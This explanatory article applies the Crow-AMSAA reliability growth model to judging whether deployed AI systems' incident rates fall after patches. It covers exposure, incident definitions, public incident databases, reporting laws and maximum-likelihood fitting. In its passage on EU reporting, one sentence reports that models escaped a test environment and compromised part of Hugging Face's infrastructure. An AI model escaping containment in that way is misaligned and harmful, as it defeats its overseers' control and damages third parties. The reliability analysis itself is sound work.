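# Estimating whether incident rates of deployed AI systems fall after patches: the Crow-AMSAA model and its zero-inflated versions

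## The question and the model in outline

The Crow-AMSAA model is a statistical model of how often a repairable system fails while engineers find and fix its faults. Larry Crow developed it in the 1970s at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), and defence programmes have used it since to judge whether a new weapon or vehicle is becoming more reliable during testing. One of its two parameters, an exponent, shows whether failures are getting rarer. Operators of AI systems have a similar problem after release, when they patch a system because it has failed and then have to find out whether it fails less often.

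Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that can look up orders and issue refunds, for 200 client accounts. Each account is one deployment, meaning an installation whose record the company can follow separately. The company counts 14 incidents in the month before a patch and 9 in the month after, with about the same amount of use in each. An incident is an event that meets a definition of failure the company wrote down before counting, and a patch is any dated change meant to reduce incidents. All 23 incidents occurred in 12 of the accounts. Management needs to know whether the incident rate fell. The count fell, but counts go up and down even when nothing has changed. It is also unclear how to interpret the 188 accounts with no incidents, since some may never have used the refund tool.

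### Incidents as a random process

Statisticians describe a record like this with a counting process, N(t), the number of incidents up to time t. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, allows time to be any measure that never decreases, such as operating hours or kilometres driven. For AI systems, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest miles, task-hours or tool calls (requests from an AI agent to another piece of software). Such a measure is called exposure, and a count can't be converted to a rate without it. If use of the refund agent had halved after the patch, 9 incidents would correspond to 18 at the old level of use, so the incident rate would have risen even though the count fell.

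The simplest model of N(t) is the Poisson process, for which the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) gives three conditions. The numbers of incidents in non-overlapping periods are independent, the chance of exactly one incident in a very short period is proportional to the period's length, and the chance of two or more in such a period is negligible. The count over any period then has a Poisson distribution, so if the expected count is μ, the probability of exactly n incidents is e^(−μ) μⁿ / n!. The factor of proportionality in the second condition is the intensity, the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure at a given moment. When the intensity is constant, the process is homogeneous and the expected count is intensity times exposure.

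In this simplest case, if the refund agent's true expected count were 14 every month, a month with 9 or fewer incidents would still occur about one time in nine without any patch. The evidence for an improvement is weaker than that figure suggests, because 14 is only one month's count. The same formula gives the probability of no incidents as e^(−μ). Twenty-three incidents over 200 accounts average 0.115 per account, so if every account were equally prone to incidents, about 178 would have none by chance. Chance alone could therefore account for most of the accounts without incidents in the example.

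The three conditions allow the intensity to vary with time t. If it does, the process is a non-homogeneous Poisson process, whose expected count by time t is the area under the intensity curve from 0 to t. The independence condition still applies, and it is a strong assumption for some AI systems. Pan and colleagues describe agents with persistent memory that keep reusing a stale or unsupported entry. Such an agent can produce a run of incidents from one cause, and that run provides less information than the same number of unrelated incidents.

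### The power law

The Crow-AMSAA model is a non-homogeneous Poisson process with one particular curve for the intensity. The expected number of incidents by time t is

λt^β

and the intensity, which is the derivative of that expression, is

λβt^(β−1).

The scale parameter λ is the expected number of incidents by t = 1, so its value depends on whether t is in hours or thousands of hours. People usually want to know the shape parameter β, which determines how the intensity changes as exposure accumulates. The intensity falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1 (the model then reduces to the homogeneous Poisson process), and rises if β is above 1. For example, if t is in thousands of task-hours and λ = 2, the system has two expected incidents in its first thousand hours, whatever the value of β.

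| Shape | Expected count by t = 1, 4, 16 | Intensity at t = 1, 4, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| β = 1 | 2, 8, 32 | 2, 2, 2 |
| β = 1.5 | 2, 16, 128 | 3, 6, 12 |

With β = 0.5, eight expected incidents in sixteen thousand hours give an average rate of 0.5 per thousand hours, but the intensity at the end of that period is 0.25 per thousand hours. The current intensity is always β times the average rate to date. An operator who divides total incidents by total exposure will therefore overstate the current rate if the system is improving and understate it if the system is deteriorating.

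When β is below 1, the formula gives an infinite intensity at t = 0, which no real system has. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the Pentagon uses these models, lists this among the ways the power law departs from physical reality. In planning work, engineers avoid the problem by assuming a constant rate over the first phase of testing and using the power law only after that.

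### From Duane's plots to a military handbook

The power law began as a straight line on a graph. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published an analysis of failures in several complex electromechanical and mechanical systems that were still in development. Duane divided the cumulative number of failures by the cumulative test time and plotted the result against test time, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a downward-sloping line:

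ln(N(t)/t) = ln λ − α ln t.

Taking exponentials gives N(t) = λt^(1−α), which is the power law with β = 1 − α. The same algebra explains why software for these models still draws log-log plots. *Crow AMSAA* (2026), the manual for the statistics package JMP, explains that the logarithm of λt^β is a linear function of the logarithm of t, so the plot for a fleet that follows the model is a straight line and an analyst can see departures by eye.

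The growth rate α varies between programmes, although Duane thought it could be taken as 0.5 everywhere. The Department of Defense lists growth rates from past programmes, and for systems with usage measured in time or distance, α ran from 0.23 to 0.53 (β from roughly 0.47 to 0.77), with a mean of 0.34. At the mean, ten times as much testing cuts the intensity by a little over half. These figures come from military hardware in development, where a team stops to analyse failures and has a budget for removing them, and there is no particular reason to expect a deployed AI system to match them.

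Duane's line made no allowance for chance. Two systems with the same underlying reliability will scatter differently around it, and the line alone is not enough to distinguish scatter from a real difference. In 1974, Crow treated the line as the expected count of a non-homogeneous Poisson process. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, a page from a maker of reliability software, credits this step with making statistical procedures possible: confidence intervals, tests of fit, and estimates of β by maximum likelihood instead of a line drawn through points.

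The Department of Defense based the first edition of its handbook, MIL-HDBK-189, on Duane's and Crow's work. It published the handbook on 13 February 1981 and revised it in 2009 and 2011. According to the National Research Council, the power law became the standard growth model in defence acquisition. One of the model's several names, "Weibull process", is confusing because the model's intensity has the same form as the failure rate of a Weibull distribution, but that distribution describes the time to a single failure, while the process describes a sequence of failures.

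According to EverySpec's *MIL-HDBK-189 Rev. A*, an entry in an online library of standards, the handbook's 2009 revision is not intended to cover the planning and testing of reliability growth in software. Software failures count only if they occur during a system's tests and meet the failure definition. The National Research Council gives a reason for caution, which is that conventional code always works or always fails on a given operation, so the randomness lies in when users call on it. A generative model can answer the same request differently on two occasions. That arguably makes a random process a more natural description of an AI agent than of ordinary software, but it doesn't show that the intensity follows a power law.

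### Repairing an incident and fixing a fault

A minimal repair restores service but leaves the system about as likely to fail as it was just before the failure. ReliaSoft's *Repairable Systems Analysis* gives the example of replacing a car's failed water pump, after which the car runs again but all its other parts are as old as they were. In Lindqvist's formal version, the intensity after a minimal repair is exactly what it would have been had no failure occurred.

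The Department of Defense uses "fix" only for a change to an item's design, its manufacturing process, or the way people operate and maintain it that is intended to improve reliability. Redesigning a pump's seal is a fix, but replacing the pump with an identical one is a repair.

For an AI system, restarting a stuck agent is a minimal repair. So is giving an apology and a refund to a customer who received a wrong answer, which settles the incident but leaves the next customer with the same question at the same risk. Retraining the model, adding a filter that blocks a class of outputs, and removing the agent's access to the refund tool are fixes. Pan and colleagues also treat retraining, policy revision and tighter gates (checks that an action must pass before it takes effect) as fixes, but they call them "repairs". If a self-modifying system changes itself and keeps the change, they would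 also log that change as a versioned repair and compare N(t) before and after it.

Some actions fall in between. Clearing the memory of one agent that keeps reusing a false record removes the cause for that agent but changes nothing for the rest of the fleet. For that agent, the action is close to what Lindqvist calls perfect repair, which returns a system to a state as good as new.

A patch may only partly fix a fault. The handbook's measure of this is the fix effectiveness factor, the fraction by which a fix reduces the failure rate of the fault it targets. If one fault in the refund agent causes 6 of the 14 expected incidents a month, and the patch is 70 per cent effective against it, the expected count drops by 4.2, to 9.8. The observed count of 9 is consistent with that drop, but it could also have occurred by chance even if the patch had no effect.

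The power law can predict a lower intensity than the planned fixes could achieve. Suppose engineers intend to address faults that cause half of all incidents, and their fixes are 70 per cent effective on average. The intensity can then never fall below 65 per cent of its initial value, because the unaddressed faults still contribute 50 per cent and the addressed ones 15 per cent. With β below 1, however, the power law's intensity keeps falling towards zero as exposure accumulates. The Department of Defense advises planners to compare the end of their curve with the level that the intended fixes could reach. An operator who extends a fitted curve a year ahead needs to make the same check.

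People apply the same formula to systems whose faults are fixed and to systems that are only repaired, and β means something different in each case. In a development test, engineers fix faults as they go, and a β below 1 indicates that the fixes are working. ReliaSoft applies the formula to customers' cars, which mechanics only return to service with minimal repairs. There, a β below 1 means that early-life failures tail off as the car ages, without any fix. So good patches would make the intensity fall in an AI fleet, but a fall alone doesn't show that the patches caused it.

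### Smooth curves and sudden patches

The Department of Defense handbook derives the power law from a step function. It assumes that the intensity is constant between modifications and drops at each one, and that the count in each interval is Poisson with mean equal to the intensity times the interval's length. The power law approximates these steps with a smooth curve. The approximation is fair when the steps are many and small, but the handbook states that the model will not fit data with large jumps in reliability.

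The National Research Council objects that under the power law, reliability keeps improving during stretches of testing when nobody changes the design. It finds a 1993 model by Sen and Bhattacharyya more plausible, in which reliability rises only when a design change is made. The objection seems right as a description of what happens, but how much it matters depends on how the operator works. If a team adjusts prompts and filters every few days, the result is close to the power law's smooth curve. But if a company replaces the underlying model in every account overnight, a curve fitted across that date will spread one large change over months in which nothing happened. Comparing the rates before and after the date is more natural in that case.

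### Deployments with no incidents

An account with no recorded incidents may be one that could have had an incident but hasn't yet, or one that could never have had one. ReliaSoft reproduces repair records for the automatic transmissions of 34 cars, in which car 18 had reached 17,955 miles without a repair. Its transmission could have failed, whereas a car with a manual gearbox could not have had an automatic-transmission repair at any mileage. A deployment that cannot have the incident under study is called a structural zero. For example, if the incident is a wrongful refund, an account with the refund tool switched off is a structural zero. Zero-inflated models assume that some unknown share of the fleet consists of structural zeros, and that share has to be estimated from records in which the two kinds of account look the same.

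## Defining the incident, the deployment and the exposure

The refund agent's 188 incident-free accounts are incident-free only under the company's own definition of an incident. Some of them would have had incidents if the company had also counted wrongful refunds that the agent attempted but a spending limit blocked. The figure of 188 also depends on what the company treats as one deployment, and any incident rate depends on how it measures use. An operator should make these choices before fitting a curve, because anyone who makes them afterwards can, perhaps without noticing, pick definitions that make the patch look effective.

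### The failure definition

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 there was no consensus on what an AI incident is. Their working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. It leaves out what they call issues, such as a flaw in an agent's instructions that hasn't yet led to any event.

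According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), two of the best-known public collections of AI incidents treat near misses differently. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from news articles, accepts an alleged near-harm as an incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news automatically, classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards, separate from incidents.

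Whether near misses count as incidents can decide whether a patch appears to have worked. Suppose the refund agent's patch is a check that blocks suspicious refunds. The agent may attempt as many wrongful refunds as before, but most of them are now near misses. The number of harmful events falls, while the total number of harmful events and near misses stays the same. Both results are correct, and the company has to decide which one it cares about. The new check may also log attempts that nobody could see before the patch, in which case a count that includes near misses will rise. Near misses are only worth counting if the operator could detect them equally well before and after the patch.

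Severity needs written rules too. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity, measured by a weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.31. The sample is small, but the reviewers differed this much while following the same written criteria. If one person grades the incidents before a patch and another grades those after it, a difference between the graders could easily be mistaken for a change in the system. A simple precaution is to have one person regrade every incident at the end, in random order and with the dates removed. Operators who grade with a language model should use the same version throughout. When MIT had models rate the same incidents three times, average consistency ranged from 69 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to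 94 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Counting serious and minor incidents separately is better than adding up severity scores, because Poisson models describe counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied severity weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 to 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents. Only three incidents received a 10 and none received a 50, although people had died in some of the crashes. The severity field in the data apparently recorded something other than physical harm.

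The definition must also state when several events count as one incident. If an agent reuses one false memory and issues six wrongful refunds in an hour, counting them as six incidents violates the Poisson assumption that incidents are independent. The company could count all refunds from one cause on one day as a single incident and record the number of refunds beside it. Public databases also group events inconsistently. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the OECD monitor may split one event into several if the news articles appear more than four days apart, while a single entry in the AI Incident Database can cover hundreds of instances of harm.

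### What counts as one deployment

The smaller the unit counted as a deployment, the more deployments have no incidents. The refund agent had 23 incidents in 12 of 200 accounts. The other 188 accounts had none, while the Poisson formula predicts about 178 by chance alone. If each account runs ten copies of the agent and the company counts each copy as a deployment, between 1,977 and 1,988 of the 2,000 copies have no incidents, depending on how the incidents cluster. The Poisson formula predicts 1,977, so the apparent excess of ten incident-free accounts could disappear just because the company changed what it counts as a deployment.

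For questions about structural zeros, the natural unit is the level at which somebody decides whether the incident is possible. Administrators switch the refund tool on or off for a whole account, so the account is the sensible unit. It is also safer if copies within an account share a memory, because one false entry could then cause incidents in several copies.

### Measuring exposure

Exposure should include only use in which the incident could have happened. For wrongful refunds, that means conversations in which a customer asks for a refund. If the company divides incidents by all conversations, a surge of questions about delivery dates will lower the incident rate even if the system has not improved.

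Exposure can usually be measured in more than one plausible unit. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives three for healthcare: every model output, every decision in which a clinician responds to a model's recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same harms give very different rates depending on the unit. For judging a patch, the size of the rate matters less than whether the patch changes the number of units counted. If a new version of the refund agent makes twice as many tool calls per request, incidents per tool call can halve while customers are no better off. Customer requests are a better unit here because the patch has little influence on how many arrive.

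### Choosing a clock

The t in the power law can be calendar time since launch, the age of each deployment, or cumulative fleet exposure, which is the total use of all deployments since launch. The same incidents can show a rising rate under one of these measures and a falling rate under another.

Suppose a fleet's cumulative exposure t months after launch is x = t², in thousands of task-hours. The operator keeps fixing faults, and the expected number of incidents by exposure x is 10x^0.7, which equals 10t^1.4. So β is 0.7 when measured against exposure, which means the system is improving, but 1.4 when measured against calendar time, which makes it seem to be getting worse. The last two columns below show the intensities at the end of each month.

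| Month | Exposure to date | Expected incidents to date | Per month | Per thousand task-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 26 | 18 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 70 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 144 | 324 | 38 | 1.6 |

The monthly figure really has almost tripled, and someone who staffs a complaints desk needs to know that, but an engineer checking whether the fixes are working needs the figure per task-hour.

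The calendar exponent equals β on the exposure clock multiplied by the exponent of growth in cumulative use. If use per month is constant, the two clocks give the same β. If cumulative use grows as t², the monthly number of incidents rises when β on the exposure clock is above 0.5. In the military programmes that the Department of Defense lists, β averaged about 0.66, so a fleet that improved at that pace while its use grew this fast would seem to deteriorate on a calendar plot.

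The age clock suits machines that wear out, such as a car, whose transmission wears with that car's own mileage, whatever happens to other cars. With centrally patched software, an incident in one account leads to a fix that every account receives. A customer who joins in month twelve starts with a version that has had a year of fixes prompted by other customers' incidents. The age clock would group that customer's first week with the first weeks of customers who joined at launch and used a much worse version. All accounts share the faults the operator has found and fixed, and the number of these grows with the use of the whole fleet. For the same reason, an operator should place each patch at the fleet exposure reached on its date.

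The fleet clock works less well when different versions run side by side. If the operator patches half the accounts in March and the rest in June, both versions are running between those months, and their incidents can be separated only with a record of which accounts had which version. Age is also worth recording when an agent accumulates memory, since stale entries may build up with each account's use.

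Autonomous vehicles in the United States are a real example of incident counts rising while the rate falls. Crashes reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles. The crash counts come from mandatory reports, although one crash can generate several. The mileage is much less certain. For 2025 the researchers extrapolated from milestones published by the robotaxi company Waymo, using the average of two estimates of its share of the miles, 49 and 68 per cent. Using either estimate alone would give a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so it seems fairly certain that the rate fell, but not by how much.

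### What public incident databases leave out

Most AI systems have no published measure of use. Santoro points out that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting or detecting more of the failures, or deployment may have doubled. A published account of an incident adds one to the numerator of a rate but gives no information about the deployments that ran without trouble, so a rate can't be calculated from such accounts alone, however many there are.

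Abraham and colleagues checked how closely such a collection follows an official count. They took 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents, described in 565 reports, from the AI Incident Database for July 2014 to February 2025. For comparison they used collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Companies testing autonomous vehicles in the state must report each collision within ten days, and they declare their mileage every year in the same filings that list disengagements, the moments when a test vehicle leaves autonomous mode. The two series overlap for 85 months. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months. Its percentages fit 85, so the mistake is probably in the dates.)

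The monthly counts were barely correlated (0.123). Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant. The researchers also sorted each month of each series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of incidents. The phases matched in 15.3 per cent of months, against 9.7 per cent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.062. Some of that disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 54 per cent of the overlapping months while the DMV series had incidents in every month. The phases could therefore have matched in at most 46 per cent of months.

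The sources also count different things. The AI Incident Database covers several jurisdictions, and its 75 incidents include a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software. The DMV counts collisions in California. So a weak correlation is unsurprising even if both sources recorded everything within their scope. The comparison is good evidence against using news-based counts in place of collision counts, but it doesn't measure what share of collisions goes unreported in the news.

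In the full series of 128 months, 57 per cent of months had no incident. The series has 75 incidents, an average of 0.59 a month, and a Poisson distribution with that mean has zeros 56 per cent of the time, so the share of months without incidents is not a reason to use a zero-inflated model. Abraham and colleagues considered zero-inflated models but did not use them.

Delay is a more serious problem for anyone judging a patch. On average, 170 days passed between an incident and its report, but the delays varied widely, and the log-normal curve the researchers fitted to them has a median of only about 17 days. If an operator's reports followed that curve, a month after a patch about 44 per cent of that month's incidents would have been reported, compared with about 64 per cent from the month before. A patch that did nothing would therefore seem to have cut incidents by 30 per cent. Internal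 logs are usually faster than newspapers, but customers can take weeks to notice a wrong charge. The operator can wait until late reports have stopped arriving, or estimate the missing share from past delays and correct for it.

The date used for each incident also matters. When Abraham and colleagues dated incidents by when they happened, a regression on the full series showed counts rising by about 44 per cent every 37 months. They note that using report dates had produced a decline.

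The researchers could compute a rate for the 48 months with mileage data. Raw counts were flat, with a slope of −0.007 incidents a month, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They take this to suggest that growth in deployment, rather than growing risk, accounts for the number of incidents. The evidence for a decline in the rate is thin. The slope's p-value was 0.274, so a slope at least that far from zero would appear more than a quarter of the time if the rate had no trend. The calculation uses 39 incidents, and it divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California, so growth elsewhere could distort the trend.

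The paper includes something close to a test of patches. It compares the six months before and after each of 17 events, including fatal crashes, new regulations and company decisions, and finds no significant change for any of them after correcting for multiple comparisons. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV records dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AI Incident Database shows a small increase at the time of the suspension, because the press was writing about Cruise, so an analyst using only that database would have missed the drop.

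### Monitoring questions and the case for trends

Mengesha and colleagues accept that public data are poor and try to specify when an analyst can still use them. The analyst begins with a monitoring question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For the refund agent, the analyst could ask, "Among accounts with the refund tool switched on, in how many conversations requesting a refund does the agent wrongly pay one each month?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares how much each grew.

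Each estimate has an evidence tier. Tier 1 is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings. Tier 2 combines partial sources and stand-in measures, and tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. Tier 4 is abstention, used when the experts' range spans more than two orders of magnitude or they cannot agree. The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence in the answer. Separately, the software that searches incident databases gives no trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. These rules are useful mainly because they stop an analyst from treating missing data as an absence of harm.

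Their main example, which depends heavily on a tier 2 estimate, is how often chatbots respond badly to American users who seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers estimate that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the proportion fell from 60 to about 33 per cent. However, they calculated the bad responses by multiplying the conversations with all companies' chatbots by failure rates derived from OpenAI's figures for its own models, so the improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's figures. The AI Incident Database had two full matches for 2024, too few for a trend under the software's rule.

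Mengesha and colleagues defend using biased data to compare two periods because a stable bias cancels out. If people report a constant share of incidents, the recorded rate is that share multiplied by the true rate, and the share drops out of the ratio between the rates after and before a patch. Similarly, if every incident has the same independent chance of being recorded, the recorded incidents still follow a power law with the same β but a smaller λ. An operator who hears about one incident in ten can still estimate β, though less precisely.

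The mathematics is right, but it deals only with reporting, so the analyst still needs to know how exposure changed. Nor can the analyst safely assume that the reported share stays stable around a patch. For an incident to reach a public database, somebody has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the database's maintainers have to find it and accept it as within scope. The scandal that prompts a patch can change several of these steps at once. If the reported share rises from 10 to 15 per cent while the true rate falls by a third, the recorded rate doesn't change. A gradual drift in the reported share also biases the estimate of β. If the share grows in proportion to x^0.3, a fleet with a true β of 0.7 will appear to have a β of 1.

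A rise in the share of incidents reported distorts the trend less when that share is already high. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 per cent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. That share can rise by at most a tenth, whereas a share of 10 per cent could rise tenfold. This problem is therefore much smaller for an operator with complete logs of its own system than for an outsider with a news database.

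### What reporting laws supply

Operators rarely share those logs. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability, because a company that records harm caused by its product may have to give that record to people suing it. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database in the hope that companies and governments would contribute, but writes that this has not happened as intended.

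Existing laws require reports of only the most serious incidents. The EU AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A wrongful refund would rarely meet this definition.

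Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI disclosed one such incident after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that future incidents may not be reportable. The reports don't seem to give a full count yet, since in late November 2026 the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

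Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Article 73 will probably produce little incident data before those dates.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to a few frontier developers. Mengesha and colleagues say that both laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and that neither requires the reports to be published. They add that the EU doesn't have to combine or publish its reports either. Even full compliance would therefore give outsiders only a few severe cases and no exposure figures. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill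 to define AI incidents and open a path to federal reporting.

### The minimum record

For the foreseeable future, the data for judging a patch will have to come from the operator's own records. Those records need a row for every deployment, including those with no incidents, and a row for every incident.

| Field | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident time | When it happened and, separately, when the operator learned of it | Late reports make recent patches look effective |
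| Deployment | A permanent identifier for the account, vehicle or agent | Nobody can tell one troubled account from twelve |
| Version | The model, prompt, filters and permissions in force at the time | Staged rollouts mix patched and unpatched use |
| Exposure | Relevant use per deployment, by day or week | A growing fleet looks like a worsening one |
| Severity | A grade under rules written in advance | A new grader looks like a new trend |
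| Patch date | When each deployment received the change | Incidents fall on the wrong side of the comparison |
| Entry and exit dates | When observation of each deployment began and ended | Absent deployments pass for incident-free ones |

Exposure is the hardest field to reconstruct later, because operators often delete usage logs after a few months but keep complaints for years. The company should record why each customer left as well as when, since a customer who cancels after a wrongful refund will have no further incidents. If an account can lose and regain the refund tool, the company should also log each change of permission. Some structural zeros can then be identified directly from the log instead of estimated with a model.

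## Fitting the power law to incident times

An analyst with complete records can estimate β from the cumulative exposure at which each incident occurred. Suppose a company runs a fleet of AI agents that pay invoices, counts a payment to the wrong supplier as an incident, and fixes faults as it finds them. In its first million task-hours the fleet has ten incidents, at 10, 25, 60, 110, 180, 270, 390, 520, 700 and 900 thousand task-hours. In these invented figures, every gap between incidents is longer than the one before, which is tidier than real data would be.

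Each incident time is the reading on the fleet clock when the incident occurred. The Department of Defense times prototype failures in tests the same way, by adding up the hours on all the prototypes when one fails. The fleet is then treated as a single system with incident times t₁ to tₙ, observed up to a fixed time T. Here n = 10 and T = 1,000, with time measured in thousands of task-hours.

### From the likelihood to the estimates

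Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that would have made the recorded incidents most probable. To write down that probability, divide the observation window into very short slices. A slice with an incident contributes the intensity at that moment, λβtᵢ^(β−1). The slices without incidents together contribute e^(−λT^β), the Poisson probability of no incidents when the expected count is λT^β. Multiplying everything gives the likelihood, which Alenezi and Tsokos (2020), in *Bayesian Reliability Analysis Of The Power Law Process*, write in an equivalent form:

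L = λⁿ βⁿ (t₁ t₂ … tₙ)^(β−1) e^(−λT^β)

Its logarithm is easier to work with:

ln L = n ln λ + n ln β + (β − 1) Σ ln tᵢ − λT^β

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each parameter is zero. For λ this means n/λ = T^β, so the fitted curve always passes through the observed total at time T. For β it means n/β + Σ ln tᵢ = λT^β ln T. Replacing λT^β with n and rearranging gives

β̂ = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

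λ̂ = n / T^β̂

current intensity = β̂n / T

| Incident | Time tᵢ | ln(T/tᵢ) | Expected incidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.61 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 25 | 3.69 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.81 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 110 | 2.21 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 180 | 1.71 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 270 | 1.31 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 390 | 0.94 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 520 | 0.65 | 7.0 |
| 9 | 700 | 0.36 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 900 | 0.11 | 9.4 |

The logarithms add up to 18.40, so β̂ is 10/18.40 = 0.544 and λ̂ is 0.234. The current intensity is 0.0054 incidents per thousand task-hours, or about 5.4 per million, compared with an average of 10 per million over the whole window.

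The average of the ten logarithms is 1.84, and β̂ is one divided by that average. With a constant intensity, the average would be close to 1. Early incidents have large logarithms, which lower β̂, and the first three account for 60 per cent of the sum. If the first incident had occurred at 1 instead of 10, β̂ would be 0.483. Moving the last incident from 900 to 999 would change β̂ by only 0.003. The company should therefore be most careful when dating the incidents just after launch, when its logging is probably at its worst.

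An operator doesn't need to delete incidents whose cause it has since fixed, which the Department of Defense considers an advantage of the model. The current intensity is β̂n/T, so the ten incidents already count as only 5.4.

### The small-sample correction

β̂ is too high on average, by a factor of n/(n − 1), which makes an improving system appear to improve more slowly than it does. With ten incidents the excess is 11 per cent. The remedy is to put n − 1 in the numerator, which gives 9/18.40 = 0.489 and lowers the current intensity to 0.0049. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, uses the corrected value throughout. The Department of Defense uses it only for checking the fit. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

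NIST's worked example is useful for testing software that fits the model. A prototype ran for 1,500 hours and failed at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours, while a review board fixed the cause of each failure. The corrected estimate of β is 0.4835 (NIST reports one minus this value, 0.5165, as the growth slope). The military handbook's example for individual failure times is a poor test because its text reports 45 failures but its table lists only 27. The handbook's β̂ of 0.826 is for the 45 failures, and the times in the table give 0.716.

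The older method of drawing a line through Duane's log-log plot can give a quite different β from maximum likelihood. For 56 failures that Crow used as an illustration, *The abcd Reliability Growth Model* (Jones, 2024) reports a growth rate of 0.283 from the plot, equivalent to a β of 0.717. Maximum likelihood gave a β of 0.927. A handful of very early failures take up much of a logarithmic axis, so a line fitted by eye or by ordinary regression follows them too closely.

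### When observation stops at an incident

The formulas above assume that the end of the observation window does not depend on the incidents. This is false if the company runs its analysis because the tenth incident has just happened. T is then the time of the last incident, which contributes ln(T/T) = 0 to the sum, so the other nine terms carry all the information about β. The formula for β̂ does not change, but the corrected version has n − 2 in the numerator.

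If the company had stopped at 900, the logarithms would add up to 17.34, β̂ would be 0.577, and the corrected value would be 0.461. The two stopping rules give similar answers with ten incidents. With four, the corrected numerator would be 2 instead of 3, so the company's stopping rule would matter a good deal.

### Counts by week or month

Many operators know only how many incidents each month had. The same model works if the analyst places the end of every month at the fleet exposure reached by then. The groups don't need to be equally long. If group i runs from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ and has Fᵢ incidents, β̂ is the value that satisfies

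Σ Fᵢ [ (tᵢ^β ln tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁^β ln tᵢ₋₁) / (tᵢ^β − tᵢ₋₁^β) − ln T ] = 0

where t₀ ln t₀ counts as zero. A computer solves this by trial and error, and λ̂ is again n/T^β̂. The Department of Defense requires at least three groups, at least two of them with failures.

If the invoice agents' incidents are grouped into four blocks of 250 thousand task-hours, the counts are 5, 2, 2 and 1, and β̂ is 0.50 instead of 0.54. The approximate standard error rises from 0.17 to 0.22. Most of the lost information is from the first block, because its count doesn't show that three of the five incidents happened almost immediately. Weekly counts for the first months would recover much of that information, even if the company kept only monthly counts afterwards.

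### Testing whether there is a trend

The ten incidents became less frequent, but that can also happen by chance when the intensity is constant. The usual test for a power-law trend uses the same sum of logarithms, doubled:

2 Σ ln(T/tᵢ) = 36.8

Lindqvist (2014), in *Trend testing for NHPP*, derives this statistic's distribution when there is no trend. If the intensity is constant and n incidents have occurred, their times are independent and uniform between 0 and T. For an incident at time t, twice the logarithm of T/t then has a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, so the sum over all n incidents has a chi-squared distribution with 2n. This result is exact, so the test is valid even for a handful of incidents. When observation stops at an incident, the degrees of freedom are 2(n − 1).

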